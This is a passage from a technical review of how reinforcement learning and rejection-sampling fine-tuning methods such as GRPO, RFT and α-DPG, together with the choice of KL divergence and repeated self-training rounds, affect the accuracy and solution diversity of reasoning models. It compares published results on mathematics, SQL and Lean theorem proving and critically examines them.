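where A is the answer's advantage, G the group size, s the negative log-probability of the answer, and s̄ the group's average s. An unlikely answer has a high s. The estimate is negative for correct answers that were already likely, because rewarding them concentrates the model's output further. It is also negative for incorrect answers that were already unlikely, because penalising them removes a rare alternative.

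The method proceeds in four steps.

1. Sample eight answers and compute their advantages as usual.
2. Remove answers with the most negative h until the remaining values no longer add up to less than zero.
3. Put back any incorrect answers that step 2 removed.
4. Subtract a weighted average from the remaining advantages, so that they balance again, and make the usual GRPO update.

On Qwen3-4B, this removed about one answer in eight from the groups that gave a gradient. Entropy on the training problems ended at more than five times GRPO's level. Pass@32 averaged 75.2% over four competition benchmarks, compared with 63.5% for GRPO, a difference of roughly 14 problems out of 130. Deng and colleagues give no pass@32 for the base model, so the result doesn't show whether the trained model kept the base model's coverage.

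To measure variety in reasoning directly, they also had a second language model summarise the reasoning in each answer, then used a similarity score to convert the summaries into an effective number of different approaches. On harder questions this number was 2.90, compared with 2.42 for GRPO, and on easier ones 1.91, compared with 1.83. The summaries cover incorrect answers too, so much of the variety on the harder questions may come from incorrect answers.

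The next table shows Qwen3-4B's scores when Deng and colleagues changed which answers they removed. Each score is an average over ten benchmarks, mostly in mathematics.

| Answers removed | Advantages rebalanced | Average score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | – | 63.0% | 0.053 |
| Likely correct ones | yes | 65.9% | 0.214 |
| Unlikely incorrect ones | yes | 65.3% | 0.204 |
| Both | yes | 65.1% | 0.243 |
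| Likely correct ones | no | 16.0% | 0.020 |

Removing unlikely incorrect answers raised entropy nearly as much as removing likely correct ones. So penalising a rare mistake can narrow the model further, while penalising a common one frees probability for other answers. Without rebalanced advantages, the penalties outweighed the rewards and training collapsed. This fits the eventual decline that Zhu and colleagues saw when they trained on incorrect answers alone.

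Higher entropy did not always come with higher coverage. DAPO, a GRPO variant with a looser clipping bound, ended with twice the entropy of Clip-Cov, another variant (0.180 against 0.090), but had a lower pass@32 (69.4% against 76.9%).

### The answer for on-policy training

When both methods sample from the current model, training only on correct samples does not improve coverage and probably reduces it. The strongest evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, whose correct-only model had lower accuracy and lower pass@256 on MATH than the GRPO model. Jin and colleagues found similar results for the two methods, which suggests that the size of the loss depends on training details, especially how each method weights problems and how many updates it makes per batch. Both experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the size of the loss on other models is uncertain.

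Any advantage that RFT has must therefore come from something other than discarding failures. The obvious candidate is that single-round RFT trains on a fixed pool of samples, which can restore solutions that have become rarer during training. None of these experiments included a correct-only run on a fixed pool, so they did not test this explanation.

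## Experiments that change only the divergence

If the direction of the KL divergence decides how much coverage a model keeps, changing the divergence should change coverage even when the verifier and the on-policy sampling stay the same. Kruszewski and colleagues tested this on formal proofs. Their best model for coverage solved 15 more of 200 held-out theorems than GRPO, but was less accurate on a single attempt. GRPO with a strong KL penalty came close to the same coverage. The direction of the divergence is therefore only one possible explanation for the gain, because the strength of the pull towards the base model also changed.

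### Rewarding answers that have become rare

The method, α-DPG, uses a family of divergences with one adjustable number, α. At α = 0 the divergence is the forward KL, and as α approaches 1 it approaches the reverse KL. In each training step, the current model gives four answers per problem, and each answer receives a pseudo-reward

R(y, x) = min( [p(y | x) / π(y | x)]^(1−α) − 1, 10 )

where p is the filtered target and π the current model. The update subtracts the average pseudo-reward of the other three answers and then follows the ordinary policy gradient.

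A wrong answer always gets −1, because its target probability is zero. A correct answer gets more as its probability falls further below the target. In the running example, suppose training has left the three correct solutions with probabilities of 0.84, 0.05 and 0.01.

| Answer | Target | Current model | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First solution | 0.75 | 0.84 | −0.11 | −0.08 | −0.06 | 0.000 |
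| Second solution | 0.20 | 0.05 | +3.00 | +1.83 | +1.00 | +0.001 |
| Third solution | 0.05 | 0.01 | +4.00 | +2.34 | +1.24 | +0.002 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 0.10 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

At α = 0.999, all correct answers get nearly the same reward, so the method is close to plain reward maximisation. At low α, the rare solutions get much more reward than the common one. A group of four correct answers gives GRPO no gradient, but with this method it still shifts probability towards any that have become too rare.

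Training on fresh samples normally removes the pull towards the base model's mix of solutions, but dividing by π restores it. A solution that appears a fifth as often as it would under p gets five times the weight. At α = 0, without the upper limit, the average update is therefore Σ p ∇ log π, the same as in RFT with an unlimited pool for that prompt.

The limit of 10 keeps a few very large ratios from making the updates noisy, but it also weakens the reinforcement of the rarest solutions. Once a solution falls below about one-eleventh of its target share, its extra weight at α = 0 no longer makes up for how rarely it is sampled. If it becomes too rare to be sampled at all, it gets no reinforcement, whereas a fixed pool would still contain it.

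The formula for p also includes Z, the base model's success rate on the problem. Kruszewski and colleagues estimate Z from the four answers already sampled, as the average of π_base(y | x) v(y, x) / π(y | x), with a minimum of 0.0001. If the estimate uses only those four answers, no ratio p/π can exceed four. A lone correct answer then gets a ratio of exactly four, however rare it has become, and the limit of 10 never applies. This is hard to reconcile with their report that training at low α is unstable without the limit, so their code may differ from this description in some detail. Estimating Z from so few answers seems to do little harm, since computing it in advance from 128 base-model samples gave no clear advantage.

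### α also changes the strength of the pull

A theorem in the same paper splits the α-divergence into a cost for wrong answers and a cost for changing the balance among correct ones. With s for the model's success rate on a prompt and π⁺ for the model with its wrong answers removed,

D(π, p) = (1 − s^α) / (α(1 − α)) + s^α D(π⁺, p)

As α approaches 0, this becomes the split of the forward KL that Huang and colleagues use. As α approaches 1, only the first term grows without limit. The next table compares two faulty models in the running example. One has lost the third solution but makes no mistakes. The other keeps all three solutions in the right ratio but gives wrong answers 10% of the time.

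| α | Cost of losing the third solution | Cost of 10% wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.105 |
| 0.25 | 0.201 | 0.139 |
| 0.5 | 0.101 | 0.205 |
| 0.9 | 0.057 | 1.005 |
| 0.999 | 0.051 | 100.0 |

At α = 0.25, the divergence penalises losing a solution that makes up 5% of the target more than being wrong a tenth of the time. At α = 0.999, the penalty for losing the solution is about 1/2000 of the penalty for being wrong that often. Reward maximisation with a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.001 gives the same ratio, so near the reverse-KL end, 1 − α acts like β. Lowering α therefore both changes the direction of the divergence and strengthens the pull towards the base model's mix of solutions.

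### Results on Lean theorems

The base model was DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned to write Lean proofs. Kruszewski and colleagues took 10,000 problems known to be solvable and held out 200 for testing. They trained on the rest for 200 steps with 512 proofs per step, which is only about ten proofs per training problem over the whole run. They then sampled 256 proofs per test problem.

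In the table below, "lost" counts problems that the base model solved at least once and the trained model never solved, and "gained" counts the reverse. Premise entropy measures how varied the models' choices of existing lemmas were in the sampled proofs.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 | Lost | Gained | Premise entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% | – | – | 4.14 |
| Pass@k training | 55.9% | 87.5% | 2 | 4 | 4.27 |
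| GRPO, strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3 | 4 | 3.94 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 4 | 7 | 3.90 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3 | 7 | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% | 6 | 6 | 3.86 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 5 | 4 | 3.47 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | see below | see below | 2.60 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 16 | 6 | 2.54 |

GRPO solved 11 fewer problems than the base model. The published breakdown shows that it lost 24 problems, but the breakdown also lists 49 as unsolved, while a pass@256 of 81.0% means 38. The breakdown and the pass@256 score therefore probably come from different evaluations. RLOO and GPG, which also maximise reward without a KL penalty, lost 15 and 14 problems and gained five and three, respectively. On one test problem, GRPO produced the same proof in all 16 attempts.

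The model trained with α = 0.25 has the highest pass@256, but it solves only four more problems than the base model. It gains seven and loses three, which gives p = 0.34 in a sign test. The evidence for losses under pure reward maximisation is stronger. The model trained with GPG loses 14 problems and gains three, which gives p = 0.013.

Pass@k training, which rewards a group of proofs if at least one is correct, barely changed the model. It used half the learning rate of the other runs and groups of 32 proofs instead of four, so its high coverage may be due as much to these milder training settings as to the objective.

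### Coverage at equal accuracy

The models with the best coverage also had the smallest gains in accuracy. Only a comparison of models with similar pass@1 can show whether the divergence affects coverage apart from this difference in accuracy.

Enough runs score around 70% at pass@1 to compare their coverage. Four α-DPG runs with α between 0.95 and 0.98 average 69.6% at pass@1 and 83.9% at pass@256. GRPO, RLOO and ReMax, all without a KL penalty, average 70.0% and 82.3%. The difference in coverage is about three problems out of 200. The α-DPG run at α = 0.96 does much better, with 69.6% and 86.0%, but at α = 0.97 pass@256 is only 81.5%. Such a small change in α should hardly matter, so the nine-problem gap between those two runs gives an idea of how noisy the scores are.

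The pattern is similar at lower accuracy. A GRPO variant from *Rewarding the Unlikely*, which favours less likely correct proofs, reached 67.7% at pass@1 and the same pass@256 as α-DPG with α = 0.9. GRPO with the strong penalty was within 1.3 points of α-DPG with α = 0.25 at pass@1 and solved three fewer problems, even though the penalty is a reverse KL, which is supposed to discard rare solutions.

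On this benchmark, α mostly sets where a model falls on a trade-off between accuracy and coverage that other methods also follow. Kruszewski and colleagues describe α-DPG as matching or outperforming the reinforcement-learning baselines across much of that trade-off, and the averages support this, though by a small margin. Adjusting α is a reliable way to trade one for the other, which is useful in practice, but the experiment gives only weak evidence that a forward divergence keeps more coverage than a reverse one at the same accuracy.

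### What the α = 0 run implies for RFT

The paper's theory treats RFT as a special case, but the experiments include no RFT model. The closest substitute is the run at α = 0, which uses the same target and divergence. It solved 14 more problems than GRPO but scored 8 points lower at pass@1, as one would expect from the mass-covering argument.

An actual RFT run might have turned out differently. α-DPG avoids RFT's finite pool by drawing new proofs from an improving model, and the verifier rejects fewer of these, as Kruszewski and colleagues point out. It also avoids RFT's neglect of hard problems by giving every problem the same number of samples and scaling rewards within each problem. But unlike RFT's pool, it does not keep proofs that the model has stopped producing. The result supports on-policy training with a forward-leaning divergence, and supports RFT only to the extent that these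 differences don't matter.

### Anchoring the problems a model already solves

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds a forward KL term to reinforcement learning. Before training, the base model attempts every prompt eight times. Prompts that it gets right at least six times (for Llama) or seven times (for Qwen) form a "near-perfect" set, and the rest form an exploration set. On the exploration set, the model trains on the reward with no KL term. On the near-perfect set, it minimises only KL(π_base || π), using answers that the base model generated before training.

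This forward KL uses the base model's unfiltered distribution, which includes wrong answers, so in principle it differs from RFT's. In practice, the two are nearly the same, because the base model makes few mistakes on these prompts and the method stores only one answer per prompt, and only if it is correct. The forward-KL version in effect combines reinforcement learning on hard prompts with single-round RFT on easy ones. With one stored answer per prompt, it cannot directly preserve several solutions to the same problem, but the stored answers together still reflect the range of ways the base model solves problems.

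A second version uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average and treats both alike.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL queries, using 8,958 prompts from the Bird dataset. They tested it on Bird, on Spider, another SQL benchmark, and on six mathematics benchmarks unrelated to the training. The last column averages pass@k over the six mathematics benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64 depending on the benchmark. The DAPO and GRPO runs had no KL penalty, and the reverse-KL run had a weak one of 0.01.

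| Training | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| DAPO | 60.0% | 69.0% | 71.1% | 76.7% | 52.6% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL on near-perfect prompts | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
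| Jensen–Shannon on near-perfect prompts | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

On Bird, the models trained with forward and reverse KL have almost the same accuracy and pass@16, and both fall short of the base model. They differ more outside the training data, where the forward-KL model leads at pass@16 by 5 points on Spider and by more than 12 in mathematics. In mathematics, it also keeps all of the base model's average score. Unlike the Lean results, this is a difference in coverage between models with nearly equal accuracy on the task they were trained for.

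The reverse-KL model does worse in mathematics than models with no penalty. Li and colleagues attribute this to reverse KL focusing the model too closely on the training distribution. But the penalty applies only to SQL prompts, so it should have little effect on mathematics, and their explanation can't be checked from the table.

### Separating the anchor from the data split

The forward-KL method changes the divergence and also removes the easiest prompts from reward training. Suqin Yuan and colleagues found that training on such prompts can lower coverage by itself. Comparing runs with different weights on the Jensen–Shannon term helps separate the effects of the two changes. At a weight of 0.01, the term has very little effect, so that run is close to DAPO with the easiest prompts removed.

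| Training | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO on all prompts | 69.0% | 76.7% |
| Near-perfect prompts anchored, weight 0.01 | 68.1% | 80.8% |
| Weight 0.05 | 70.9% | 83.8% |
| Weight 0.2 | 72.4% | 84.1% |

On Spider, more than half of the improvement over DAPO (4.1 of 7.4 points) came with the first step, when the anchor was still weak. On Bird, the first step did not help, and all of the gain came from the stronger anchor. Greedy accuracy on Bird also rose from 59.8% to 62.8% as the anchor's weight increased over this range.

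A further test kept the Jensen–Shannon divergence and changed how many prompts it applied to.

| Prompts anchored | Number | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved 8 times out of 8 | 692 | 61.4% | 73.5% | 87.2% |
| At least 7 | 1,529 | 61.3% | 73.6% | 87.2% |
| At least 6 | 2,248 | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% |
| At least 5 | 3,175 | 60.2% | 74.0% | 88.9% |
| All, with reward training on all as well | 8,958 | 57.4% | 76.6% | 90.3% |

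Anchoring every prompt gives the highest pass@16 on both benchmarks and the lowest greedy accuracy on Bird, slightly below GRPO's. It is also the only setting with a higher pass@16 than the base model on Bird. The divergence is the same in every row, so the difference comes from how much of the data is used to anchor the model. The first row does well for its number of prompts partly because Li and colleagues kept all eight answers to each one. That gave them about 5,500 stored answers, more than in either of the next two rows. They recommend this setting because it doesn't require selecting among right and wrong answers.

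### The same method in mathematics

Li and colleagues also trained on mathematics problems and averaged pass@k over seven benchmarks, again with k between 8 and 64.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.1% | 65.4% |
| GRPO | 51.8% | 67.7% |
| Reverse KL | 49.6% | 68.0% |
| Forward KL on near-perfect prompts | 54.4% | 70.4% |
| Jensen–Shannon on near-perfect prompts | 54.2% | 70.7% |

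The Qwen result is weaker than it looks because the forward-KL model's entire 2.4-point average lead over the reverse-KL model comes from five AIME problems. The average gives each benchmark the same weight, including two AIME tests with 30 problems each. The differences on the other five benchmarks cancel out.

The Llama result is broader, since the forward-KL model matches or beats the reverse-KL model on all seven benchmarks. GRPO lowered Llama's average pass@k by 3.3 points while raising its average accuracy by only 0.9, so a model can evidently lose coverage without becoming much more accurate.

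### Direction, strength or a smaller gain

The effect of anchor strength has the most consistent support. Stronger anchoring went with higher coverage under a reverse KL, as in the Lean runs with and without a penalty, and under a Jensen–Shannon divergence on SQL. In both cases, anchoring beyond a certain point also lowered accuracy.

A smaller gain in accuracy explains much of the Lean result, because models with similar pass@1 had similar coverage regardless of the divergence used. It does not explain the SQL result, because the forward-KL and reverse-KL models were equally accurate on Bird but differed widely elsewhere.

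The direction of the divergence may therefore have some effect, but the SQL runs do not isolate it. The reverse-KL run applied a weak penalty to prompts on which it was also maximising reward, while the forward-KL run removed the reward from its anchored prompts. A fair test would use the same prompts for both, tune the penalty weights until pass@1 matched, and compare pass@k at large k. Li and colleagues tried stronger reverse-KL penalties, but with coefficients above 0.02 the model learned no better than DAPO, so they kept 0.01.

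Experiments by GX-Chen and colleagues also suggest that the direction of the divergence is not enough by itself. A penalty in either direction did not produce varied outputs with the original rewards, but both worked once they rescaled the rewards to favour rarer good answers. However, they aimed for an even spread over good answers, which is a more demanding goal than keeping the solutions a base model already has.

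Even a clear effect of direction would not show whether the effect comes from a different optimum or from protecting rare solutions early in training. Kruszewski and colleagues propose testing this by starting with a low α and raising it during training. If the final model still has high coverage, the early protection matters. If it ends up like a model trained at high α throughout, the final objective determines coverage. They leave this experiment to future work.

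The SQL result may be the most practical finding for RFT. Combining reinforcement learning on harder prompts with a fine-tuning loss on the base model's own correct answers to easy ones gave higher pass@16 than GRPO on both SQL benchmarks, without lowering greedy accuracy. RFT may therefore be more useful for preserving coverage when it is part of an RLVR run than when it replaces one.

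## Diversity over repeated rounds of filtered self-training

Iterated RFT lacks the fixed pool that may be RFT's main advantage, so a solution missed in one round may be absent from all later data. In some experiments on this loop, the variety of solutions rose for a round or two, while in others it fell steadily. Differences in the strength of the starting model and the settings between rounds probably explain much of the disagreement. Loops without a verifier can also lose variety, so the verifier is not the only possible cause of the loss.

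### Early gains from weak starting models

The most favourable results are from 2023 and early 2024, when the models were much weaker. Singh and colleagues trained Google's PaLM 2 models on the 7,500 MATH training problems and on 2,342 introductory programming problems from the APPS benchmark. In each round, they sampled 32 solutions per MATH problem and 64 per APPS problem. After training, the largest model had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k they measured, usually with the widest gap at k = 1. On MATH, the most common final answer among 64 attempts was correct for 48.8% of problems, compared with 44.0% for the base model.

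They also grouped MATH problems by the base model's success rate. The average success rate rose in every group, including problems the base model solved less than 25% of the time. Some problems could have become unsolvable even as their group's average rose, but the pass@k result suggests that gains outweighed any such losses.

Later rounds added little. Accuracy on MATH rose from 41.0% after the second round to 41.9% after the third. On APPS, the second round lowered test accuracy while training accuracy continued to rise. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has about a third as many training problems as MATH.

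Havrilla and colleagues tracked solution diversity across rounds of expert iteration starting from pretrained Llama-2 models. They measured exact diversity, which treats two solutions as the same only if their text is identical, and trace diversity, which treats them as the same if they perform the same sequence of calculations.

Both measures rose over the first two rounds. Trace diversity then levelled off or, in some cases, fell slightly, while exact diversity kept rising for the larger model. After four rounds, that model seemed to write a different text on every attempt, although its trace diversity had peaked two rounds earlier. The extra variety in the later rounds was therefore mostly in the wording.

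The early rise in diversity is probably due largely to rising accuracy. The pretrained models answered at most 6% of questions correctly with greedy decoding, so they had few correct solutions to vary. Havrilla and colleagues found that diversity rose most in the rounds when accuracy rose most. A stronger base model has less room for such gains. In Chaudhry's experiment, the base model solved 98% of the test puzzles within 64 attempts, and after three rounds of iterated RFT it solved 96.7%.

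### Later rounds that narrowed the model

Wu, Li and Liu (2024) found in *Progress or Regress?* that diversity fell over the rounds. They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on human solutions. In each later round, they sampled 50 answers to every training problem from the current model and trained it further on the correct ones. The tasks were GSM8K, MATH, a commonsense quiz and short Python programs.

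Greedy accuracy rose on all four tasks, then flattened or slipped after four or five rounds. For Mistral-7B, the best round raised it from 61.8% to 68.9% on GSM8K and from 11.6% to 15.4% on MATH. To measure diversity, Wu and colleagues drew 50 answers per problem from each round's Mistral model and separated the correct ones from the incorrect ones. They used three scores:

- the variety of short word sequences, from single words to runs of five;
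- one minus the average similarity between the answers' sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning;
- the number of different equations divided by the total number of equations.

All three fell over the rounds, among correct and incorrect answers alike.

The equation score exaggerates the fall among correct answers because it drops as accuracy rises, even if the model chooses its equations exactly as before. Suppose each correct answer contains one equation, and the model chooses evenly among five. Ten correct answers contain about 4.5 different equations on average, for a score of 0.45. Forty correct answers almost always contain all five, for a score of about 0.125.

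Two other results are harder to explain this way. The score based on the average similarity between two answers also fell, and that average does not depend systematically on the number of answers. The equation score for incorrect answers fell too, although it should have risen as accuracy improved and incorrect answers became fewer. The narrowing therefore seems real, but its size is uncertain.

Wu and colleagues did not report pass@k for the later models, so their experiment doesn't establish a loss of coverage. (Their "correct answer coverage" is the average accuracy over many samples, which is closer to pass@1.) To test whether the later models had gained new abilities, they took the problems that a later model solved with greedy decoding and the first fine-tuned model did not, then gave the first model up to 64 attempts at each. It solved nearly all of them. The extra rounds mostly made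 the model choose correct answers it could already produce, much as Yue and colleagues later argued for RLVR.

The gains also went disproportionately to easy problems. When Wu and colleagues trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH algebra, iterated RFT lowered overall accuracy and widened the relative gap between the easiest and hardest levels. A 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model improved on MATH but still lost diversity on GSM8K over its five rounds. This model is not exactly comparable to the smaller ones because its training alternated RFT with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one.

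*Mind the Gap* (2024) also reports that gains saturate and the "effective diversity" of the model's answers declines, in experiments with several model families, tasks and ways of verifying answers. In a more recent example from formal theorem proving, pass@k fell late in *Goedel-Prover-V2*'s expert iteration.

The older finding that accuracy saturates after a few rounds still looks sound. The finding that iterated RFT raises pass@k at every k is less likely to hold for current models, because it came from base models with much more room to improve.

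### What changed between one round and the next

The three older experiments differ in almost every setting that could affect diversity.

| Setting | Havrilla and colleagues | Singh and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples per problem | 96 | 32 or 64 | 50 |
| Sampling temperature | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Truncated sampling | none reported | 40 likeliest tokens | top-p of 0.95 |
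| Each round starts from | the pretrained model | the pretrained model | the previous round's model |
| Removal of duplicates | yes | none reported | none reported |
| Cap on answers per problem | none reported | 10 | none reported |
| Data from earlier rounds | kept | replaced | replaced |
| Result | diversity rose for two rounds, then levelled off or fell | pass@k above the base model's | diversity fell |

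Havrilla and colleagues' choices should all favour diversity more than those of Wu and colleagues. The opposite results are consistent with this, but they don't establish which choice mattered. The starting models also differed, since Wu and colleagues began with models already fine-tuned on human solutions.

Restarting from the base model does not seem to reduce accuracy. Havrilla and colleagues call it crucial for the best performance, and Singh and colleagues found similar accuracy on APPS whether they restarted or continued training the same model. Neither group measured how restarting alone affects pass@k, so the tentative suggestion in *Echo Chamber* that restarts help preserve diversity is still unconfirmed.

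**Temperature.** *B-STaR* (2024) finds that the best sampling temperature and reward threshold change as training proceeds. Its method therefore chooses both again in every round, using a score that balances exploration against exploitation. It computes the score on only 600 MATH problems, which keeps the extra computation small. The threshold has no use with a binary verifier because any value between 0 and 1 accepts the same answers, as Singh and colleagues point out. Choosing the temperature again each round would still make sense.

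Drawing more samples per problem makes a round less likely to miss a rare solution. More samples generally helped in *B-STaR*'s preliminary trials, so the method uses as many as the computing budget allows. Havrilla and colleagues' version with four samples per question lost little accuracy, but they did not report its coverage, which may have fallen more.

Yuan and colleagues got similar accuracy with and without duplicates in single-round RFT, but none of the iterated experiments isolates the effect of duplicates on coverage. The evidence on capping the number of answers per problem is also indirect. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned on one randomly chosen correct answer for each of about 5,000 MATH problems. This beat fine-tuning on one human solution per problem, and the full method, with up to ten answers per problem and three rounds, did better still. A cap of one therefore seems to lower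 accuracy somewhat, though the extra rounds may account for part of the difference.

Keeping the data from earlier rounds should restore some of the protection of a fixed pool. Suppose a solution makes up 5% of the first round's data and no later model ever produces it. After four equally large rounds, it still makes up 1.25% of the combined data, whereas replacing the data each time would have removed it after the first round. Havrilla and colleagues kept earlier data but did not test the loop without it, so how much keeping it helps diversity or reduces accuracy is unknown.

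Averaging weights is the remedy with the best direct evidence. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can both lower pass@k as a model converges on a single line of reasoning. Its remedy, WiSE-FT, averages the weights of an early and a late checkpoint from the same fine-tuning run. The averaged model had higher pass@1 and pass@k on several mathematics datasets and at several model sizes, whereas changing the temperature or stopping early improved one measure but worsened the other. The averaged models were also a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

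Those experiments averaged checkpoints from ordinary fine-tuning, so they don't show what averaging after every round of RFT would do. *Goedel-Prover-V2* is closer to that setup because it averaged weights at the end of its expert-iteration stage.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* also estimates that ordinary sampling falls tens of percent short of the best possible pass@k, which would come from submitting the k most likely distinct final answers. If a model gives one wrong answer 98% of the time and the correct answer 2% of the time, it needs 35 independent attempts for an even chance of success, while the ideal method is certain to succeed within two. So a model that has lost diversity may still be able to produce the correct answer but use most of its attempts repeating other answers, as the models in Yang's study did on locked problems.

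### Self-training without a verifier

Training a model repeatedly on its own unfiltered output shows what resampling does by itself. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, did this with GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. In each of nine generations, the model wrote continuations of passages from books and then trained on all of them. The experiment had no verifier and no correct answers, so it is a control for iterated RFT, not an example of it.

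Srivastava varied the temperature at which the model wrote its training text, then measured every model with the same sampling settings. The next table compares the ninth generation with the original model. Word types are the distinct words in a text. Collision entropy is −log₂ Σ p², where p is each word's frequency, and it is higher when two randomly chosen words are less likely to be the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a held-out novel, so a higher ratio is worse.

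| Training temperature | Change in word types | Change in collision entropy | Perplexity, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −95% | −1.50 bits | 11.6 times |
| 0.90 | −87% | −0.89 bits | 7.8 times |
| 1.00 | −43% | +0.94 bits | 3.8 times |
| 1.10 | +85% | +4.87 bits | 8.1 times |
| 1.25 | +172% | +6.62 bits | 45.0 times |

At temperature 1, the two diversity scores moved in opposite directions. In the first 13,000 words, the trained model used 24% fewer different words than the original, but its collision entropy was 0.91 bits higher because it spread its usage more evenly over the most common words. The word "the", for example, fell from 4.9% of the text to 1.8%. In samples of at most 1,000 words, however, the trained model used more different words than the original.

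Solution diversity could mislead in the same way. In the running example, the three correct solutions have shares of 75%, 20% and 5%, and two random correct answers use different solutions 39.5% of the time. If the third solution disappears and the other two become equally common, that figure rises to 50%, but the number of distinct solutions falls from three to two. A report that gives only one of these scores could therefore show diversity either rising or falling, depending on which score it uses.

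Scores based on short word sequences, such as the one Wu and colleagues used, are no more reliable. At temperature 1, the share of distinct two-word and three-word sequences changed by less than 0.03, even though the vocabulary shrank and the model became much worse at predicting human text.

A smaller vocabulary does not always mean a worse model either. When Srivastava fine-tuned GPT-2 on human text, the models lost about 36% of their word types but predicted the held-out novel better than before. At a training temperature of 1.25, the model's vocabulary nearly tripled, but its perplexity rose 45-fold. A high temperature would probably do less harm in RFT, because a verifier would discard much of the nonsense it produces.

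Truncated sampling had a more consistent effect. Srivastava compared a top-p of 0.8 with untruncated sampling in ten settings covering several models and five languages. The truncated loops lost 59% to 92% of their word or character types. The untruncated loops ranged from a 58% loss to a 46% gain, and in every setting the untruncated loop ended with more diversity. Singh et al. and Wu et al. also truncated their training samples, but less severely.

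### Selecting text for its variety

A filter can also slow the loss of diversity if it selects for the right property. In *No Model Required*, Mitchell (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own text for six generations, continuing from the previous weights each time. The model wrote 80 documents per generation, and 40 became the next training set. Again, nothing checked whether the text was correct. Mitchell compared three ways of choosing the 40: at random, by the model's own next-token entropy, and by how rarely each document repeats earlier phrases.

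The randomly filtered loop soon became repetitive. By the sixth generation, the loop that selected for few repeated phrases had 42% more distinct three-word sequences, a 30% larger vocabulary and 19% less repetition than the random loop. Selecting by the model's entropy did not significantly improve these scores. Mitchell attributes this to the base model's entropy, which mostly reflected how familiar each topic was and was a poor measure of the variety within a document.

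It is not very surprising that the phrase-based filter succeeded, because it selects for nearly the same property as the scores used to evaluate it. Mitchell also ran only one loop per filter, and the significance tests compare documents from the three final models, so they do not establish that another run would give the same ranking. Still, the experiment separates the effect of resampling from the effect of the filter, because all three loops resampled equally often and their outcomes differed by filter.

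### Filtering or resampling

A binary verifier gives all correct solutions to a problem the same score, so a fall in diversity among them must come from how each round samples and fits its data. Wu and colleagues saw such a fall when they used a temperature below 1, truncated sampling and no data from earlier rounds.

The unfiltered experiments confirm that resampling alone is enough to reduce diversity. Srivastava's models lost vocabulary even at temperature 1 without truncation. Huang and colleagues saw entropy fall when they rewarded every answer, right or wrong. They propose a penalty for reinforcement learning that acts only on the distribution over correct answers, so that the model can become more accurate without changing the relative frequencies of its correct solutions.

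The verifier still affects how fast this happens, because it leaves fewer answers to learn from. Under the simple resampling model described earlier, a problem with 40 correct answers among its 50 samples loses about 2.5% of its solution diversity in a round, while a problem with four correct answers loses about 25%. An unfiltered loop would train on all 50 answers in both cases and lose about 2% of the diversity among all answers. Filtering therefore speeds up the loss most on hard problems, where the model produces the fewest correct solutions.

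When RFT pools samples across problems, filtering can reduce the model's diversity even with unlimited samples, because training strengthens the strategies that work on easy problems. In the example based on Liu's model, one round cut the share of attempts using the strategy needed for the hardest problem from 40% to 9.3%. Without the verifier, that share would have stayed at 40%.

Falling entropy alone cannot show which kind of narrowing has happened, or whether the model has merely stopped giving wrong answers.

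Singh and colleagues compared three rounds of 32 samples per problem with a single round of 96, but only at pass@1. The single round reached 40.3% on MATH, 1.6 points below the third round. Comparing pass@k at large k would also have been useful, because the single round used the same total number of samples but never sampled from a fine-tuned model. Any advantage it had there would show how much the extra rounds had lowered pass@k. To isolate the verifier's effect, an experimenter could run a second loop that keeps the same number of answers per problem but chooses them at random, and then compare how quickly the mix of correct solutions narrows in each loop.
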